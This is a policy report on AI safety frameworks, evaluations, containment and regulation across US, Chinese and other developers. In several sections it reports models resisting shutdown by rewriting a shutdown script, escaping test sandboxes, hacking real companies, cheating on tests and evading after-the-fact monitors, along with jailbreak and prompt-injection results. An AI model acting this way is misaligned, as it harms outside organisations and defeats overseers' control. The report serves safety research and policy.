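Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, because a dangerous model can look safe if they do this poorly. A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it, and a user who removes the refusals will get the answer. A model may also fail a hacking task on its first attempt or without the right software, then succeed when testers give it another attempt and the software.

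### What a framework adds

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes its core as an if-then rule: if a model reaches a certain level on a risk measure, the company's protections must reach a certain level too. For example, if a model can attack a company network from start to finish, its developer might have to protect the model's parameters from skilled thieves and show that its filters block nearly all requests for such attacks. If the protections aren't ready, the developer stops until they are.

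METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not kept the promise.

METR looked for nine elements in each policy. The table adds up its findings for each company.

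| Company | Home country | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft | US | 9 | None |
| Google DeepMind | UK (American owner) | 9 | None |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 9 | None |
| Amazon | US | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | US | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; elicitation |
| xAI | US | 6 | Conditions for halting development; elicitation; timing of tests |
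| Naver | South Korea | 5 | Thresholds; security of parameters; conditions for halting development; elicitation |
| NVIDIA | US | 5 | Thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; elicitation; timing of tests |
| Cohere | Canada | 4 | Thresholds; conditions for halting deployment and development; elicitation; timing of tests |

A developer's size and nationality only partly explain which elements its policy lacks. The policy of Magic, a small start-up, has more of the elements than that of NVIDIA, one of the world's richest companies. Elicitation is the element most often missing, and five of the twelve policies lack it. Some gaps may reflect a different purpose, since Cohere and NVIDIA focus more on risks in particular uses of AI than on catastrophes.

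Counting DeepSeek, at least thirteen companies have such a policy, assuming none of the other twelve has withdrawn its own. The number is probably higher, because Californian and European laws now put pressure on large developers to have one.

### How strong are the promises?

A company can write a paragraph on each of the nine elements without committing to much. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, therefore scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

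Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often left companies free to decide later.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Copying would raise a typical company's score from 20% to 75% on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, but only from 17% to 28% on risk analysis. So the main obstacle in governance is that good practices haven't spread, while in risk analysis, companies have little good practice to copy.

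The low scores are partly due to the standard. SaferAI's researchers helped develop it, and aviation had decades and many accidents to learn from. The scores also measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to assess what companies do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The testing column in this table covers assessments that companies had carried out, not ones they had only promised.

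| Company | Overall grade | Testing for risks | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Safety practices were weak at some Western developers as well as Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published framework. Mistral, the leading French developer, presumably lacked a full one, since the reviewers told it to publish one. Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI law, and xAI failed despite having a published framework.

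The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its choice of indicators reflects its views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but a company could run excellent tests without signing it. Companies also earn higher grades for openness. The five that answered the survey received the five highest grades, perhaps because careful companies are more likely to answer surveys, or because their answers gave the experts more to credit.

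Both assessments rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used different approaches. The institute judges frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, so a flaw in that approach could affect both.

### Is a gap of 33 months too long?

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai published no safety framework in the 33 months from the first developer's framework in September 2023 to the index's cut-off in June 2026, although their best models trailed the frontier by less than a year. DeepSeek published one 39 months after the first. If frameworks had always been as urgent as capabilities, these developers would have been years late in publishing them.

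However, the leaders adopted frameworks well before their models became very dangerous, which gave followers extra time. By the test in the previous section, a follower is in time when p + S ≤ L. Anthropic published its framework 31 months before it announced Mythos Preview, the model with unusual hacking ability, so p is −31. DeepSeek's safety lag, S, is 39 months, so DeepSeek was in time for that level of hacking if its capability lag, L, is at least eight months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, which would make DeepSeek just in time, but AISI put the model about five months behind on hacking, which would make DeepSeek about three months late.

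The timing is probably worse for biological weapons. OpenAI judged that deep research, a research tool it released in February 2025, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats when its safety measures were off. If frontier models crossed that line in June 2025, 21 months after the first framework, and DeepSeek was six months behind, its policy would have been due in December 2025, a year before it appeared. The crossing date and the lag are both assumptions, and estimates of the lag have concentrated on general ability and hacking.

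Publishing a framework is not the same as testing, although all these calculations assume it is. Z.ai had no published framework in June, but two months later it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters to test its controls. xAI had a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found nothing in it that linked a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them and found no safety disclosure at all for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested some of those 813 privately.

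The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they are, because the count goes back to 2021, before any company had a framework. Without a matching count of American releases, it also can't show how large the difference between the two countries is. The timing of the 31 published results is more worrying, because only nine were available by launch day, the deadline that matters for an open-weight model.

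### What Chinese developers answer to

China's state rules don't appear to cover the same dangers as voluntary safety frameworks, which weakens any argument that a framework would add little because Chinese companies already answer to the state. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories that treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance, and regulators who concentrate on content. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, has said that the rules for frontier AI don't require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she said they rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

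China has also developed its own voluntary practices. In December 2024, leading developers signed safety commitments organised with CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that companies renewed them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek did not take part. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then.

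The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own framework and test results in the same month. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* says the framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. DeepSeek's new policy refers to categories of unacceptable risk from the framework's second version, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The laboratory's work thus reached a leading Chinese developer in about 17 months, less than half the time since Anthropic published its first framework. Companies may find it easier to copy a document written in their own language by people they know.

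CAICT runs the best-established state-affiliated tests. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". But it withheld most of the models' names, so buyers couldn't avoid the two high-risk models, and companies with bad results lost no customers. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that a state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

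In February 2026 CAICT expanded its tests to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. A later issue of AI Safety in China welcomed the change but noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. The first results published in 2026 were for AI agents on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse malicious tasks. Companies register for the tests voluntarily and receive certificates.

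China's official guidance has changed quickly. TC260, the committee that writes the country's main AI safety standards, has issued a new governance framework every year since 2024. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can foresee or control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered a highly effective evaluation system critical if China wants to make frontier AI safer without heavy regulation.

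Concordia AI also tests models and publishes a yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*, whose latest edition appeared in July 2026. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Much of the English-language evidence on Chinese practice comes from Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework and so has some stake in its success. Still, Concordia AI has published many unflattering results.

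### DeepSeek's new policy

In one of those results, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's filters and 12% of the time with them. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported that the company's latest model was better controlled than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

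People who download a model don't get those filters, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for them. DeepSeek's policy therefore requires the company to test any model it might release openly without the filters and monitoring used in its online service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Approval for the online service doesn't count as approval for open release.

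The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers, separately for each risk:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model that already exists. DeepSeek can release them after a standard safety assessment.
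- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but are below the frontier. They need a closer analysis of the risks, stronger protections and approval from an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek can release them openly only if the committee approves and written evidence shows a sufficient margin of safety.

The tiers depend on what other companies have released. If GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model for hacking, DeepSeek can treat anything weaker as L1. This makes some sense, since withholding a weaker model would do little to stop criminals who can already download a stronger one. But whenever a less careful company releases something more dangerous, DeepSeek's threshold for extra scrutiny rises. Stelling and colleagues had found the same feature in several earlier frameworks and warned that it could lower standards across the industry.

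DeepSeek's ethics committee will have at least seven members from management, security, legal, product and other teams, so the people who judge whether a model is safe enough will include some whose job is to launch it. Outside experts may join when DeepSeek thinks it necessary.

### Smaller developers

Most small developers don't need the full set of tests. Many adapt someone else's model or train one far below the frontier, and a trial with dozens of novices would be a waste of money for a model that knows little biology. The difficult case is a small company that further trains a powerful open-weight model. If the new version is much better at hacking, the original developer's test results no longer apply to it.

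Free tools make routine testing cheaper. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A tester supplies a set of problems, decides which tools and how many attempts the model gets, and chooses how to score the answers. Inspect then runs the test and records what the model did. A two-person team can reuse tests that others have written, much as a small website can use a free certificate from Let's Encrypt. But the team still has to choose the right threat model and recruit novices for a trial, and using Inspect doesn't oblige a founder to delay a launch.

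Adoption varies considerably among smaller developers. Magic has promised to develop detailed tests with experts before it deploys frontier coding models. Cohere sells AI to businesses, and its framework covers harms its customers might face, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. That focus may be reasonable for its products, but it helps explain why Cohere came last in SaferAI's ranking.

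### Countries without frontier developers

A country that only imports AI still has to decide what its hospitals and ministries may use, and few are ready to. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* quotes a Malaysian minister, Gobind Singh Deo, who argued that rules are not put into practice without a dedicated agency to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted developing countries to get help from richer ones before deploying AI widely.

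Even the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, don't have enough capacity to evaluate AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models. An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Two Chinese legal scholars, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models or track their spread, and propose a permanent centre for the work.

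Smaller countries could rely on tests done elsewhere, as Zambia did with a new HIV drug. In one respect this should work better for AI than for medicines, because a drug's quality can vary between batches, while every copy of an open-weight model is identical until someone changes it. If testers in London find that such a model can plan a cyberattack, unmodified copies in Nairobi can plan one too.

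Results from safeguard tests are less likely to apply in other countries. A filter that recognises a dangerous request in English may miss it in Swahili or Malay, so a country would still need people to test safeguards in its own languages. This would take much less work than repeating every capability test.

Zhou Bowen, who heads both the Shanghai laboratory and TC260's new AI safety group, has called for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results. That would require results that name the model, because a ministry in another country can't learn much from a table in which CAICT has hidden the models' names.

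### Promises to pause

Governments and companies sometimes drop safety practices after adopting them. The United States abandoned the seat-belt interlock about a year after requiring it. In AI, the clearest retreat is from the promise to stop development or release if a model becomes too dangerous to control.

Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 review set conditions for halting development. Four of the companies behind those eight, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts and urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of its policy.

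The companies face much the same problem as the toy makers with toxic paint, each of whom would lose by switching alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. They have not specified what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. There is a good argument for the condition, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if every company waits for the others, none will pause, even in the situation they wrote the pledge for.

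Earlier revisions had weakened commitments too. Stelling and colleagues found several cases without a clear justification, and argued that companies should publish a record of what they changed and why. Some changes are sensible, because a test from 2023 may be useless for a model from 2026, but without the record, outsiders have trouble telling which changes are improvements and which weaken a commitment.

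Two recent training delays make the retreat look less complete. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, reports that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to allow more time for work on safeguards. Both companies accepted costly delays without waiting for their rivals to stop, but the delays are short, and each company decided for itself when to stop and for how long.

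## Are AI security practices and safeguards spreading with the models?

A developer whose model could be dangerous has three separate jobs. It has to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, or parameters. It has to isolate the model during risky work such as hacking tests, so it can't reach computers outside the test. And it needs safeguards to stop users from misusing the model.

Progress on AI security practices and safeguards has been uneven. Most leading developers now train their models to refuse harmful requests, though some do it badly. Isolation failed in 2026 at several of the industry's richest companies. Many of the strongest safeguards stop working once anyone can download a model's weights.

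### What each job requires

| Job | Staff | Equipment | Control over access | Can a small developer afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Security engineers | Locked-down servers and networks | Few employees can reach the weights | Against ordinary criminals, but not against states |
| Isolating models | People to build, check and watch the tests | Sealed test computers and a live monitor | Strict limits on what the model can reach | Mostly |
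| Trained refusals | Researchers to train and test the model | Some extra training | None | Yes, but quality varies |
| Filters, monitoring and account bans | Engineers and investigators | Extra computing for every request | All users must go through a service | In part, with a hosting company's help |

Refusals add little to running costs because the developer does the work once, during training. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers, so they cost more to run as use grows. Monitoring also takes people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a threat intelligence team that disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and surveillance, between December 2025 and August 2026. A start-up with ten employees couldn't staff such a team.

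### Protecting the weights

In 2024 the American research institute RAND described five levels of security for model weights, defined by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop organised crime groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 should stop the operations their governments prioritise most. RAND doubted that any company could reach level 5 without a government's help.

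RAND advised companies to let fewer people access the weights and to harden the routes through which someone could copy them out. Hardening these routes works because the weights are so large. GLM-5.3's 320 gigabytes take about 43 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. If the company caps the connection at one megabit per second, copying takes a month, which gives security staff time to notice. The cap barely affects customers, because the model's answers are mostly text and need little bandwidth.

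Anthropic was still working on both measures in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in April the company decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Most teams had finished by early summer. If the engineers spent three months on it, the work took nearly 40 engineer-years, more than many small developers could supply even if they did nothing else.

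A small company can still get basic protection by renting servers from a large cloud provider, requiring multi-factor login and keeping most employees away from the model weights. That might be enough for RAND's security level 2. Eleven of the twelve policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover the security of weights, but companies have good reason to keep the details secret. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which companies do more than the basics, and customers can't reward the careful ones.

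Theft of model weights matters less to a developer that plans to release them, but it still matters until then. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners for the first two weeks, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Theft of the weights during that period would have made the delay pointless. Open-weight developers also have to prevent tampering. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that attackers can affect a model by slipping as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data.

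### Test models that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, the models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a hacking test.

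Two days later Anthropic began to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Each model was supposed to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network and was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

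In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers get Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

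Anthropic's first search also missed an incident from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for an outside review. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic, a leading developer, therefore took about seven months to notice that its model had attacked outsiders, and might have taken longer if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own incident.

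In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up because the models' written reasoning often described the targets as part of a simulation. It revised that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Those rates are too high for testers to rely on a model's restraint.

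Some kinds of monitoring would have helped more than others. When Anthropic tried new monitors that watch a test live and can block actions, they reliably caught this behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Other companies had similar failures. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which ran the test (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

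A shared testing firm can bring expertise to developers that couldn't build such tests themselves, but it can also spread one mistake to several developers. Most of these incidents did not require a clever escape. As with the poisoned cough syrups, nobody ran a simple check that would have caught the fault.

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to block internet access by default and to confirm before each test that the block works. Before starting, testers should have the model look for ways out of the test environment under close supervision. They should also make sure that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a solution outside that environment. The instructions should state which systems are off limits, and a live monitor should stop any run that goes beyond those limits. A small team can take these steps, although monitoring thousands of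 runs takes computing power.

Incidents like OpenAI's are harder to prevent, because the environment was sealed and the models found an unknown flaw in it. Defending against that takes several layers of isolation that people keep testing. Testers may also have a good reason to leave the internet connection open. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

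Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, asked what chance other organisations have if the leading developers can't contain their models. She has reason to worry, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and the developers behind the leaders will soon need stronger isolation. It is hard to tell whether they have it, since the companies that disclosed these incidents are large and American, and a small developer that keeps poor records could have had a similar incident without knowing.

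Governments have yet to require containment. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal containment requirements. In November, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed enforceable containment among the gaps in UK regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

### Safeguards that need control over access

The leading companies' safeguards against misuse have improved. AISI, the UK institute, compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the newer model's protections against biological misuse. But AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, and some leading companies' safeguards are still better than others. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons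 had a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Small chances add up when an attacker can keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* says that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 7% of the time. An attacker whom a service bans after three attempts would then have a 19% chance of success, while someone running a private copy of the model could make 50 attempts and would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and banned users can open new accounts, but the example shows how much safeguards depend on someone watching for repeated attempts.

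People can run an open-weight model without anyone monitoring how they use it. AISI explains that filters, monitoring and bans require control over access, so a developer can't apply them to every copy after release. Trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can often remove them easily. The developer also can't fix a safeguard in copies that others already have. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but a criminal can use another host or run the model themselves.

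Refusals barely slowed AISI's own hacking tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers still completed their work.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 three layers of protection, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). One system screens risky requests, another monitors the model's work, and training teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying the open release, which a researcher at Concordia AI thought was a first for a Chinese laboratory. The delay was an advance, but the weights that people download include only the training. The other two layers work only on Z.ai's service or on another service that copies them.

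Researchers are trying to build protection into the model weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* discusses designs that resist tampering and methods that make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Critics say these approaches either damage useful abilities or are too easy to undo. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which should work better for biology than for hacking, since attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

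### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, shows how much protection a leading open-weight model has before anyone modifies it. The US centre gave the model 30 plainly malicious requests for hacking help. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known ways to bypass refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack. The model seems to react more to stated malicious intent than to the danger of the work itself, and criminals don't have to state their intent.

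GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters that Z.ai may use online. This makes the comparison with American models somewhat uneven, but it is still the right one for judging the risk from downloaded copies.

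GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that someone else's AI agent will obey them. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

Resistance to hijacking may spread more easily than refusals because it protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it. Refusals protect other people, and the users most likely to do harm are also the most likely to want refusals removed.

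### How developers compare

Since 2025, Concordia AI has tested models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It calculates a risk index for each area from a model's dangerous capabilities and its performance on safety tests. In the year to its first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, the highest index on record rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemical risks.

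The same report gave results on individual safety tests, which varied widely.

| What the test measured | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful biology questions (SciKnowEval) | 40% of models refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| Refusing harmful biology questions (SOSBench) | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| Resisting 31 ways of getting around refusals (StrongReject) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
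| Honesty (MASK) | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Only the Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80 for resisting attempts to get around refusals. Models trained to reason at length were much more capable than others but had similar safety scores, so they posed a higher risk.

Some followers improved. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax for hacking, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell, as one would expect if those companies adopted safeguards late. But xAI's Grok became riskier on loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan on biology.

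Open-weight and closed models also had similar safety scores overall, except in biology, where open-weight models did worse. The tests used models as their developers released them, but users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight copy, so the scores may overstate how safe open-weight models are in use.

AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A plausible explanation is that a developer can train and test refusals with a list of dangerous questions, but nobody has an equally simple way to stop a model from deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. August's severalfold rise in the risk indices is harder to interpret because the figures came from a new version of the platform, launched on 19 July, and a change of method may account for part of the rise.

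CAICT's full results for 15 Chinese coding models, published in November 2025 and summarised in AI Safety in China, show that the models' safeguards were weak. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. Their refusal rate fell below 40% when testers used more advanced methods.

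Seven months later, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, which suggests some progress, although CAISI used different questions. Chinese companies may also be putting more people on the problem. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi was curbing offensive hacking.

### China's response to OpenClaw

Official guidance can spread quickly when a new risk affects many people at once. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and allow to use their email, files and other programs. It became popular worldwide in late January 2026. AI Safety in China describes the official response in China:

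- On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of relatively high security risks in some versions.
- In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned about malicious add-ons, known flaws, misunderstood instructions, and web pages with hidden text that could make the agent leak data.
- A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's lobster mascot.
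- CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and TC260, the standards committee, drafted a guide that covered everything from installation to removal.

Chinese agencies issued their first warning within about two weeks of OpenClaw's rise and detailed advice within a few months, far less time than an American workplace safety standard takes. The comparison favors China, because advice is much quicker to write than a binding rule and the agencies already had staff who dealt with ordinary software flaws. Even so, they didn't wait for a disaster before acting, whereas the United States had twice done so in regulating drugs.

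Warnings about OpenClaw reached many people. The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" got a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded an article about CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. These numbers measure attention, but people can share a joke or a warning without changing their settings. The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, has focused on cloud companies instead, collecting good practices and testing their security. A cloud company that supplies OpenClaw with safe settings protects customers even if they haven't read any safety advice.

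## What made safety spread faster, and would it work for AI?

Safety practices in electricity, cars, medicines and software spread fastest when one organisation could act for many users or turn away anyone who didn't comply, and slowest when thousands of people each had to make an effort for little visible benefit.

| Industry | What spread fast | What spread slowly | What carried the fast practice |
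|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Wiring rules, written before New York's first power station opened | Shock protection in older homes, about a quarter of them in half a century | Fire insurers who inspected the wiring |
| Cars | Stability control, from 7% to 80% of registered vehicles between 2004 and 2023 | Wearing seat belts, 11% of drivers 14 years after the rule for new cars | Factory fitting, then a rule for every new car |
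| Medicines | Proof of safety before sale, compulsory in the US within a year of the 1937 poisonings | Testing of batches, still missing where syrups killed children in 2025 | A regulator that could keep a drug off the market |
| Software | Web encryption, from under 30% to about 80% of page loads in five years | Signed domain names, 7% after nearly 30 years | Free automatic certificates and browser warnings |

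### Whom the laws cover

Laws helped most in these industries by reaching firms that had not adopted safety practices on their own, such as the makers of cheap cars without stability control. American and European AI laws, however, mostly bind companies that already had safety frameworks.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of AI rules and commitments as of June 2026. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and act to reduce them. They differ on which developers they cover. Most laws base this on the number of calculations used to train a model, and some also consider the developer's revenue. The California and New York dates in this table are from The Paypers, a payments news site, and the Illinois audit date is from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

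| Law | Whom it covers | Start | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | January 2027 | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Basic duties above 10^23 calculations, full duties above 10^25 or if the EU's AI Office designates the model | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions |

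Under California's law, a developer that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it does not need a safety framework.

The American laws are modest because stronger ones failed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators in California and New York later proposed requiring outside testing, then dropped the requirement. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were those that resembled what the industry already did.

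A law that copies existing practice can still be useful, because it makes that practice harder to abandon. Several leading companies have weakened their promises to pause, which none of these laws would have prevented, but a company in California can no longer quietly drop its whole framework. Maximum fines vary widely. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million in New York.

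The state laws may not last, since the Trump administration wants a light national law to replace them and has set up a task force to challenge them in court. The administration's own scheme for checking models before release, created in June 2026, is voluntary. Five companies, all of them large, have agreements of this kind with CAISI, the US government's testing centre: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

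China comes closest to requiring approval before sale. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 national technical standard for testing, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Start-ups are not exempt. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

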